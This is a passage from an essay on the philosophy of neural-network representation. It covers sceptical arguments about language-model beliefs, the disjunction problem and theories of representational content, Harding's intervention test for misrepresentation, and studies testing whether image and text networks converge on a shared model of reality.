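Many sceptics base that doubt on how developers train language models. Murray Shanahan, who later worked on the Gemma study, argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, because all it ultimately does is predict sequences. In 2021, Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which combine pieces of text according to statistical patterns without reference to meaning. Sceptics argue that training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, so nothing in the model has the function of tracking truth. They also point out that a model may agree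 with contradictory claims in different conversations.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but we track the truth about many things because it helps. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model predicting the next word of a physics textbook could likewise benefit from representing some physics. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the sceptic's inference the "redescription fallacy". They add that it overlooks most chat models' later training, which rewards things other than prediction, including honesty.

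This reply is right. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict the next move, and it developed an internal representation of the board that it used to make its predictions. But the reply shows only that training to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs. We have to examine a particular model to find out whether it has them.

Sceptics could also argue, more modestly, that a model trained to predict text needs to represent what the writer will say, and writers are often wrong. Where the writer's opinion differs from the truth, training rewards predicting the opinion. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in 2025, in experiments with artificial data, how a truth direction could still arise from prediction alone. True statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts better if it represents which kind of text it has been given.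 Such a model would represent truth in a sense, but it might also predict more falsehoods after a conversation full of them, which is close to what happened in Gemma. Later training can reward true answers directly, but in Gemma this didn't produce a direction that tracked the facts in every conversation.

A state that tracked the truth perfectly might still not be a belief. On one influential view, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. On this view, a system without reasonably stable aims would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence that language models have such aims suggestive but inconclusive. It came partly from bargaining games, in which an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been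 the one receiving offers. Language models now carry out long tasks as agents, so researchers have much more behaviour from which to judge whether a model has aims and whether the internal states that mark statements as true or false help it pursue them.

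## What makes a representation wrong

Calling an internal state a belief, or a representation in the thick sense, usually implies that it could be wrong, but it is hard to say what would make it wrong. Suppose an image classifier has a neuron that is active for horses and also for cows seen at night. The neuron may represent horses, in which case its response to the cows is an error, or it may represent "horse or cow at night", in which case the response is correct.

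### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second description. Imagine 1,000 test images, of which 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. The neuron is active for all of the first two groups and nothing else:

| Proposed content | Share of cases in which the neuron is active | Share of its activity that fits |
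| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 100 of 100 | 100 of 120 |
| Horse or cow at night | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Suppose a neuron responds to horses and sometimes to cows. We could say that it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "horse or cow" and is always right. The second description fits the neuron's responses better, and we can always find one like it by adding each apparent mistake to the content. A researcher who labels neurons by what activates them might therefore conclude that this one represents a mixture of things, when the network is mistaking cows for horses.

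Measuring how much information a representation carries doesn't show whether it is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. At first, this person reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet its states carry as much information about locations as anyone else's.

### Theories of content

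As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents what it carries information about at the end of a learning period. It carries the information that a horse is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse is 1. Suppose a neuron fires for horses and for cows at night. If the network saw no cows at night during training, the neuron fired only for horses then. It therefore represents horses, and firing for a cow at night after training is an error.

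However, the neuron would also have been active if someone had included such a cow, so it was probably never a perfect sign of horses. We could count daylight as a background condition, but we would need a reason other than wanting the right answer.

Fodor's own solution was that mistaken causes depend on correct ones. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If we retrained the network to recognise cows at night, the neuron would presumably still respond to horses. But if it stopped responding to horses, it would probably stop responding to cows at night too. On Fodor's account, the neuron therefore represents horses. However, it responds to horses only because it responds to horse-shaped patterns of light, so the same reasoning might show that it represents those patterns instead.

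Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the system that reads the signal and acts on it. A signal represents whatever has to be true for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. If later layers use the neuron to write captions, it has to be active for horses, and its response to the cow is an error. If they use it to make a car brake for large animals, the same response is correct. Several later components may read the same neuron for different purposes, so on this account it could represent something different for each.

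Karen Neander puts more weight on what produces the signal. Toads hunt flies using visual states that respond to anything small, dark and moving, and on Neander's view the states represent small, dark, moving things. Our neuron might then represent something like "horse-shaped animal", and whether its response to the cow is an error would depend on how horse-shaped the cow looked.

These theories traditionally derive functions from evolution. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment challenges them. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so according to these theories its internal states represent nothing, even though it behaves just like the original. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's solution, in which learning can also create functions. Swampman's states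 would have no settled content at first but could acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures. By the same reasoning, random weights that happened to match those of a trained network would initially represent nothing.

On Shea's account, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that explains why the system kept that behaviour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The frog has this habit because they were usually nutritious, so it fails when it catches one that isn't.

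To apply this to the horse neuron, we need to know about the training data:

- **Cows at night, labelled "cow".** Training penalised the network whenever the neuron led it to answer "horse". The neuron's function is to respond to horses, and its remaining response to cows is an error.
- **No cows at night.** Only horses helped to preserve the response, so the cow is still an error. But training never separated horses from things that look like them, which makes this verdict less secure.
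- **Cows at night, mislabelled "horse".** Training rewarded the response to cows, so the neuron's function seems to be to detect whatever the annotators called a horse.

Even the first case isn't conclusive, because training scores the network's output and not each neuron. Suppose that a second neuron is active only for cows at night, and that a later layer subtracts its value from the first:

*horse score = first neuron − second neuron*

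The score is 1 − 0 = 1 for a horse and 1 − 1 = 0 for a cow at night. Both scores are right, so training would not change the first neuron, and "horse or cow at night" would describe it better. We can't tell whether a neuron's activation is a mistake without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

Other philosophers think that representations resemble what they represent, as maps do. A single neuron has too little structure for this, so we would have to look at how its activity relates to other states. If the patterns for horses, donkeys and zebras lie close together and the pattern for cows lies further away, the network has put the cow at night in the wrong place on its internal map. But any structure resembles many things. Williams points out that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Supporters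 therefore usually add that the system must exploit the resemblance, meaning that its success must depend on how close the match is. The theory then needs an account of function too, to establish what counts as success.

Finally, the content might depend on an observer's interpretation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that follows a simple algorithm except on a few inputs. A more complicated algorithm that included those exceptions would match the network perfectly, so we can say the network makes mistakes only if we prefer the algorithm that fits less well. That preference may be justified if the simpler algorithm leads to better predictions, or if a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. For example, if further training gradually removes the neuron's response to cows, "horse" explains the direction of the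 change better than "horse or cow at night" does.

### What a language model's training selects for

Function is harder to identify in a language model because developers usually train it in two stages. The first, pre-training, rewards the model for predicting the next token. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly.

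Williams argues that pre-training and human feedback create different functions. Pre-training rewards a likely continuation even if it is false. Human feedback can discourage an answer because it is false, and that falsehood then helps explain why the model stopped giving such answers.

Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model with only pre-training would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would still write that. The same answer would be a failure for a model whose later training rewarded true answers.

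Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that human feedback matters, because it can give a model's states the kind of historical connection to the world that makes them meaningful without a person to interpret them. They think that training on images or giving the model a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They don't claim that such a model understands anything.

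This is a plausible account of how truth could become part of a model's function, but human feedback rewards truth imperfectly. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so a misconception they share will survive, much like the mislabelled cows. They may also prefer an answer for its tone. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples within a prompt can create a function, and that selection also happens between models, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

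A state inside a model can also have a different function from the model as a whole. Williams describes a model that might work out the true capital of a country and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who knows little geography. If it wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia, its output could be a successful prediction while an internal state correctly represented Canberra. So even a model with only pre-training could have states whose function is to track facts, though it might instead rely entirely on which words tend to appear together.

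To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to match the statistics of the words. If the model relies on the real relations, the first change should improve its performance more. Countries such as Australia and Nigeria are useful test cases because their names may appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals.

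Chen and colleagues tried something similar in 2023 by moving activations for city names away from the correct coordinates, as measured by a probe. Two language models became much worse at naming each city's country. Moving the activations closer to the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that the models had received no human feedback, so the researchers should have judged them by how probable their answers were, not how true. The study also didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics.

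### Harding's test for a mistake

Harding's approach is to correct the suspected mistake and see whether the output improves. In the imagined case of BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room", the test has four steps:

1. Train several probes to read parts of speech from BERT's activations at some layer. If none succeeds, BERT doesn't represent parts of speech there, so it can't be misrepresenting them.
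2. Apply the probes to "waltzes" and check that they classify it as a verb.
3. Edit the activation so that every probe's prediction moves closer to "noun", while predictions about other properties stay almost the same.
4. Let the later layers continue from the edited activation. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activation misrepresented the word.

Harding calls the edit in the third step a *correct* intervention. It is a special case of a *modify* intervention, which moves the probes towards any chosen set of probabilities *q*. If *h* is the activation and *a(h)* is its edited version, every successful and plausible probe *g* must satisfy:

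*KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))*

A *correct* intervention sets *q* to the truth, which here gives "noun" a probability of 1. If a probe gave "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the edit and 0.8 after it, its distance from the truth fell from −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, to about 0.3 bits. The other probes must also move toward the truth.

We want to know what BERT would have done if it had represented "waltzes" correctly. Swapping in the activation for "tangos" from "John danced tangos across the room" would be easier, but we would only learn what BERT does when this component is in the state it had for that other sentence.

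The output could also improve for another reason. For example, the edit might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. We could check this by making the same edit to "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If misreading the word caused the original error, the edit should make BERT less likely to accept this sentence. If the edit doesn't change the output in the original test, BERT may still have misread the word, because another layer may hold the information that determines its answer.

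Harding's test identifies which internal state led to a bad output, which we can't learn from the output alone. But it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If we test the horse neuron for "horse", we correct its response to the cow and see whether the network's answer improves. If we test it for "horse or cow at night", its response is already right, so there is nothing to correct. The researcher has to choose the property and the measure of a good output before the test begins, and Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network's history.

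### Whether representations have to be able to fail

Yetman drops the possibility of error as a criterion because accurate representations don't always lead to success, or inaccurate ones to failure. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they hold it the wrong way round against their compass. Someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways can still cross the city if they stay on the highways. In both cases, the result also depends on how the person uses the map.

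These examples are good evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee success, but they don't show that something can be a representation without being capable of error. Yetman's second map is wrong about most of Toronto, so it can misrepresent the city, and Harding requires only that error be possible in principle.

The examples do show that Harding's test can miss errors. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve a journey along the highways. The test can also miss errors that cancel out. A driver who reads every map upside down will get home with an upside-down map, but not with a corrected one. Similarly, a later layer in a network could compensate for a misrepresentation, so correcting only the misrepresentation would make the output worse. An improved output is therefore stronger evidence that a representation was wrong than an unchanged output is that it was accurate.

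Yetman also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false. This follows from how we use the word, since we stop calling something knowledge once we learn that it is false. But a state that counts as knowledge could still be of a kind that is sometimes wrong. Someone who knows that there is a horse in the field might have been in the same kind of state if the animal had been a cow.

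### Errors as false predictions

Another proposal is that a state is wrong if it leads whatever reads it to make false predictions. Suppose a network is shown the dark animal and predicts what a torch would reveal. If it confidently predicts a horse, it has made a mistake. If it gives equal chances to a plain brown coat and to black-and-white patches, the neuron may really mean "horse or cow at night". This test doesn't depend on the network's history, so it would also work for Swampman.

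The proposal gives a clear answer for a network that predicts video, because we can compare its predictions with the next frames. It is less useful for a classifier that makes no predictions about what will happen next. The proposal also doesn't identify which state was wrong when a prediction fails. For example, someone might correctly see a horse but wrongly expect it to eat meat because of a false belief about horses.

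Language models raise a different difficulty because they predict text. A state that represents Sydney as Australia's capital will help a model predict what people who believe this will write. If false predictions are the only errors, the state is wrong only when it makes the model predict the wrong words. That may be the right standard for a state whose function is to track what a writer thinks, but it can't be the standard for one whose function is to track capitals. We would still need an account of function to say which kind of state it is.

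### Whether only people can settle what is correct

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that all of these theories are mistaken about where standards of correctness come from. Fenoglio draws on inferentialism, the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that meaning comes from the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and loses standing if unable to defend it. Language models take no part in this practice, so only people enforce the standards for the models' outputs. An output can be wrong, but it isn't the model's own mistake, because the model made no commitment.

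Fenoglio doesn't think that greater capability or an internal world model would change this. On the inferentialist view, representations get their content from the practice of giving reasons, so a more detailed representation only gives people more to interpret. Even if a network keeps only the details relevant to its task, its designers chose the task. No test of behaviour could refute this position, because Fenoglio requires a place in a social practice rather than an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a place.

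The argument is strongest as an account of responsibility. A car's satellite navigation system can be wrong about a road without being to blame for the wrong turn. But researchers who say that a neuron misrepresents a cow are making a claim about a component, as if they had said that someone's visual system misjudged the length of a line. They aren't accusing the neuron of breaking a commitment. Frogs don't give or ask for reasons either, yet it seems natural to say that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. An inferentialist could reply that we are judging the frog by our own standards. That is harder to accept, because a frog that ate pellets would go hungry whether or not anyone judged it.

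Fenoglio is right that a classifier has no such needs and that people choose what it is for. But choosing a standard is different from deciding whether something meets it. Suppose the developers want a horse detector, and the network and every annotator take the animal in a dark photograph for a horse. If the animal turns out to be a cow when seen in daylight, they were all wrong by the developers' standard, and the network's answer was wrong before anyone found out.

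## Accurate, partial or relative to a purpose

An underground railway map usually has the right connections and the wrong distances. Designers enlarge the crowded centre and shrink the suburbs so that passengers can read the station names. Suppose that a map shows four stations, A to D, at equal intervals along one line. The line is really 4.2 kilometres long, so if we scale the map to that length, each gap on it comes to 1.4 kilometres. We can then score the map on three questions:

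| Stretch | Are the stations next to each other on the line? | Direction on the map and in reality | Distance on the map and in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | Yes on both | East, east | 1.4 km, 0.3 km |
| B to C | Yes on both | East, north-east | 1.4 km, 0.9 km |
| C to D | Yes on both | North, north | 1.4 km, 3.0 km |
| Score | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3, even if we allow errors of 50% |

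Calling this map accurate is only informative if we say what it is accurate about. Correcting the distances might not improve it, because the names in the centre could then overlap.

Llama-2's internal map of the world mostly puts places in the right country but is much less reliable about where they are within it. Many other networks' world models are also local or approximate. Some researchers see these models as incomplete copies of reality that should become more accurate as networks improve. Others think a representation can only be good or bad for a particular purpose.

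### The network's purpose and the analyst's

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink it was printed with. Yetman argues that the map represents the streets and not the ink, because a traveller's behaviour depends only on the information about streets. A historian of printing might instead use the same map to find out which inks a factory had in stock.

For a network, the equivalent of the traveller's purpose is the task that training rewarded. A researcher studying the network may have a different purpose, so the same internal state can be adequate for one and not for the other. A network that only predicts legal Othello moves can confuse two boards that allow the same moves without predicting any worse, but a researcher who wants to read the whole board from its activations would count the confusion as an error.

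Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also distinguishes between two aims of interpreting a network. A "model-directed" interpretation explains how the network reaches its outputs, while a "world-directed" one is meant to teach us about the subject of the network's predictions. Duede warns that researchers easily slip from one to the other. For example, one team studied a network that predicts how much energy a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. The first layer seemed to group elements by their position in the periodic table, and the team concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that the team assumed, without showing, that the layers stand for chemical properties at all.

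It seems best to let the network's task determine what a state represents, and the analyst's aim determine how much detail to report. If the analyst's aim determined what a state represents, a map would begin to represent ink when a historian studied it for its ink. The network's task can be difficult to identify, though, for the same reasons that theories of content disagree about function.

### The case for a single model of reality

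Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks learn to model the reality that produced them.

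Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten, so networks that do more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option, if there is one. Training also seems to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from developing needlessly complicated representations of their own.

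They also offer a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain training methods make the similarity of two items depend on how often they occur together. Up to a constant, the result is:

*similarity(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]*

Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 10% of moments, and both occur in 4%. Their similarity is log₂(0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1)) = 2. If each event has its own picture and its own sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures as in text, so an image network and a text network will learn the same similarities. In a similar result for colours, Huh and colleagues found that counting which colours appear together in images gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as models trained on text, and that both resembled the way people perceive colours.

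Real images and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. They also exempt specialised systems, which may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

The measure of agreement uses a set of captioned images. Each image gets a list of the *k* other images that the vision model treats as most similar to it, and its caption gets a list of the *k* other captions that the language model treats as most similar. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over the set. For example, if *k* is 3 and the lists for a cat are "dog, tiger, rabbit" and "dog, tiger, milk", the score for the cat is 2/3.

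Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with *k* set to 10, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

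### Shared neighbours, different distances

Later studies have tested which parts of this agreement are real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger networks can score higher by luck. With some measures, chance agreement increases with the number of neurons in a layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

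To correct for luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They then found the threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

*corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t)*

Any score below the threshold becomes zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. For one common measure that compares all similarities at once, the correction reduced the correlation between language models' ability and their agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items.

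You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two networks had in common. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, larger models generally shared more links. The researchers then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a 10% difference reduced the credit for a link to 0.39, and the average score fell to 35% of its original value. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative than the lower scores, because any stricter test lowers scores. These networks therefore share many of the same links, but the links differ in length.

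Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include almost anything with wheels. With millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues tested this by comparing the same images with larger and larger collections:

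| Comparison | Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- |
| Image and text networks, 1,024 items | 0.135 |
| Image and text networks, 15 million items | 0.008 |
| Two networks of the same kind, 1 million to 15 million items | 0.35 to 0.62 |

Agreement between image and text networks stayed stable when researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, so the original result holds for broad resemblance but not for fine detail.

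A further experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, gave less clear results. The correlation between image and text networks was 0.79 for the average positions of whole categories, or about 84% of the lowest correlation between two vision models. Within categories, it was 77% to 85% of the level for vision models. On these figures, image and text networks agree about as well on fine detail as on broad categories, relative to the agreement between vision models. However, the correlation across all the images was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each network, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest.

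Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. The correlation between scores on a knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test didn't correlate significantly with agreement. These experiments again used about 1,000 items, so they support the trend for broad resemblance but don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

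A caption also mentions only some of what is in an image. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement error:

*measured agreement = underlying agreement × reliability of the images × reliability of the captions*

If the underlying agreement is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 1 and 0.6, a test with one caption per image will give a score of 0.3. Kutlu estimated the reliability of captions by comparing several captions of the same scene. Correcting for it changed which models ranked highest. Before the correction, a text model with 22 million parameters scored higher than every model with 7 billion parameters. After the correction, it scored lower than a family of larger models on video clips. The corrected score measures agreement with what people typically write about a scene, which may leave out much of the scene.

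Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the networks had found the structure of reality. They learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text, so they could share omissions and mistakes.

### The case for many partial worlds

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the similarities between systems' representations. "Umwelt" is a term from biology for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. According to the hypothesis, systems develop similar representations when they have similar senses, goals, experience and resources. Where these differ, the representations should differ systematically, and neither system has to be wrong.

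Current networks have a lot in common in these respects. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, often with labels people chose. Bosch and colleagues think researchers may therefore have found one cluster of representations suited to human purposes and mistaken it for a universal one. They accept that some representations might be universal. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid object in an animal's path.

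Their evidence comes mostly from systematic differences. Some moths have visual neurons that help them navigate by the stars. Networks trained to recognise dog breeds pick up different details from those trained to find tumours, and most traditionally trained vision networks rely more on texture than people do. But much of this is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues don't expect convergence between specialised systems or between systems whose inputs contain different information. The reliance on texture could also be a weakness that disappears as networks improve.

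The Umwelt hypothesis also risks explaining too much. Bosch and colleagues say that very different systems can still share constraints "on a deeper structural level". If two systems unexpectedly agree, one can always look for a shared constraint, and living in the same physical world might count as one. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to say beforehand which constraints should matter.

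Several experiments could distinguish the two explanations:

| Experiment | Expected if capable networks approach one model of reality | Expected if shared constraints produce the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train increasingly capable networks on unfamiliar data, such as recordings of echolocation | They agree more and more with ordinary networks, up to the limit of the information they share | They form a cluster of their own |
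| Train networks on the same data for different, equally broad sets of goals | Differences shrink as the networks improve | Differences persist and depend on the goals |
| Examine how networks disagree | Disagreements are mostly unrelated errors | Networks with similar training disagree with others in similar ways |

Bosch and colleagues propose the first of these experiments and call for a wider range of goals and architectures. Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet results already provide some evidence on the last experiment's question. Six language models from different families ordered captions within a category in very similar ways, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but their orderings matched those of vision models much less closely. The difference between image and text networks is therefore systematic, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts.

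A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the text lacked information. Longer captions did increase agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because even a 500-word caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

### Networks as idealised models

Scientists often learn from models they know are unrealistic. Duede compares neural networks to a lattice gas, a simulation in which particles hop between points on a grid at regular time steps. Real fluids don't move this way, but the simulation reproduces their large-scale patterns of flow. The simulation as a whole represents a fluid, although we can't match each of its points and rules to something in the fluid. By contrast, in a simple statistical model that predicts a person's weight from their height and age, each variable corresponds to something we could measure.

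Duede thinks trained networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs clearly refer to things in the world, but we have no good reason to believe in general that individual units or layers do. A heat map that highlights an eagle's beak in a photograph may show which pixels affected the classification without showing that the network represents beaks. Changes to an image too small for people to see can also make a network misclassify it with high confidence, which would be surprising if each layer built reliably on meaningful parts from the layer before.

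This is a useful default for networks that nobody has examined closely, but it is too pessimistic about some that researchers have studied in detail. Duede's argument is mainly about units and layers, and it applies less well to directions that researchers have tested by intervention, such as those for board squares in Othello-GPT. A network could well be an idealised model overall and still have parts that each stand for something, as the dots on a railway map stand for stations.

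Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* describes a related debate about whether scientists can use a network to represent what they study. Florian Boge doubts that they can, because a network's internal structure is too hard to connect with concepts we understand. Emily Sullivan replies that highly simplified "toy" models also bear little resemblance to their targets, but still represent them because scientists interpret the models in a certain way.

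Kieval objects that scientists who use a toy model decide what its parts stand for and reason from those parts to the world, whereas users of a network usually just read its prediction and accept it. Kieval thinks probes and interventions don't remove this difference, because they mainly explain the network. In the work on Othello-GPT, for example, researchers matched parts of the network to squares on the board, but they already knew the rules of Othello, so they learned about the network and not about the game.

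Kieval proposes that a network can represent its target scientifically if its designers built relevant theory into it. The example is the protein-prediction system AlphaFold2, whose design encourages its estimates of the distances between a protein's components to be geometrically possible. For instance, if A is 3 units from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 7 from C. The built-in theory gives scientists some reason to trust that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't interpret its parts.

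But a design like this can only rule out impossible shapes. We still need to compare the predictions with real proteins to find out whether the predicted shapes are right, and a network without built-in theory could pass the same test. So built-in theory is better treated as one source of evidence than as a requirement. The debate is also about the analyst's purpose, so a network that fails as a scientific representation may still contain states that represent things for its own task.

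### Representing something for a task

Harding's tests always concern a particular task, so passing one supports the claim that a network "represents *Z* for task *D*", where *Z* is some property. Researchers often shorten this to "represents *Z*".

The longer claim, "BERT represents whether a noun is plural for choosing between 'wave' and 'waves'", is more precise because it specifies which inputs to use, what to change and what should happen to the output. It also avoids arguments about which description of a network is the true one. One network can represent the shape of an orbit for predicting a planet's path, as Kepler would have, while another represents the force, as Newton would have, and each can be good at its task.

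However, the longer claim predicts less. It gives us no reason to expect BERT to use the same state when choosing between "it" and "they", or when answering a question about how many people a story mentions. We attribute representations partly to explain many kinds of behaviour at once. Yetman borrows an example from Nicholas Shea about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from different starting points and past different obstacles. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, we have one explanation for every journey. If we instead attributed to it one representation "for reaching the feeder from the fence" and another "for reaching it from the tree", we would have little more than a list of what the squirrel did.

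In the extreme case, the task is just the 100 sentences in an experiment, and a look-up table could pass. Yetman therefore requires behaviour that would stay much the same under small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen.

Researchers can support the more general claim by testing several tasks. If they find a direction for "plural" in a task about verbs, they can use the same direction to make the same edit in tasks about pronouns and counting. If the edit has the expected effect in all three, one internal state explains the results, and we have some reason to expect the edit to work in a fourth task. If it works only for verbs, the report should limit the claim to verbs.

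Some uses require the general claim. A lie detector has to work on topics and conversations that nobody has tested, so the claim that a network represents truth for answering trivia questions would not be enough.

### How to report a partial result

A report of a partial result should state which inputs the result covers, how precise the representation is and what the network uses it for. The choice of inputs can change the result a great deal. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how far vision models agree about a single image, and shows that choosing images by this measure can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. The average agreement over one collection of images may therefore be a poor predictor of agreement over another.

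Here is how one might rewrite some common claims:

| Short claim | More careful claim |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2 has a map of the world. | From the names of places, a linear probe on Llama-2-7B can locate half of them to within 758 kilometres, largely by identifying the right country. It is unclear how much the model relies on this information in ordinary use. |
| Othello-GPT knows the board. | In games of random legal moves, linear probes identify 99.6% of squares correctly, and editing a square changes the predicted moves accordingly. Late in the game, the network may also use simpler rules. |
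| Image and text networks are converging. | On about 1,000 captioned images, more capable language models tend to agree more with vision models about which items are broadly similar. They agree much less about distances, or about the ten closest matches among millions of items. |

Stating the size of the errors lets readers judge whether the result is accurate enough for their purposes. An estimate that is off by 758 kilometres will often still put a place on the right continent, but the error is far too large for finding the nearest hospital.
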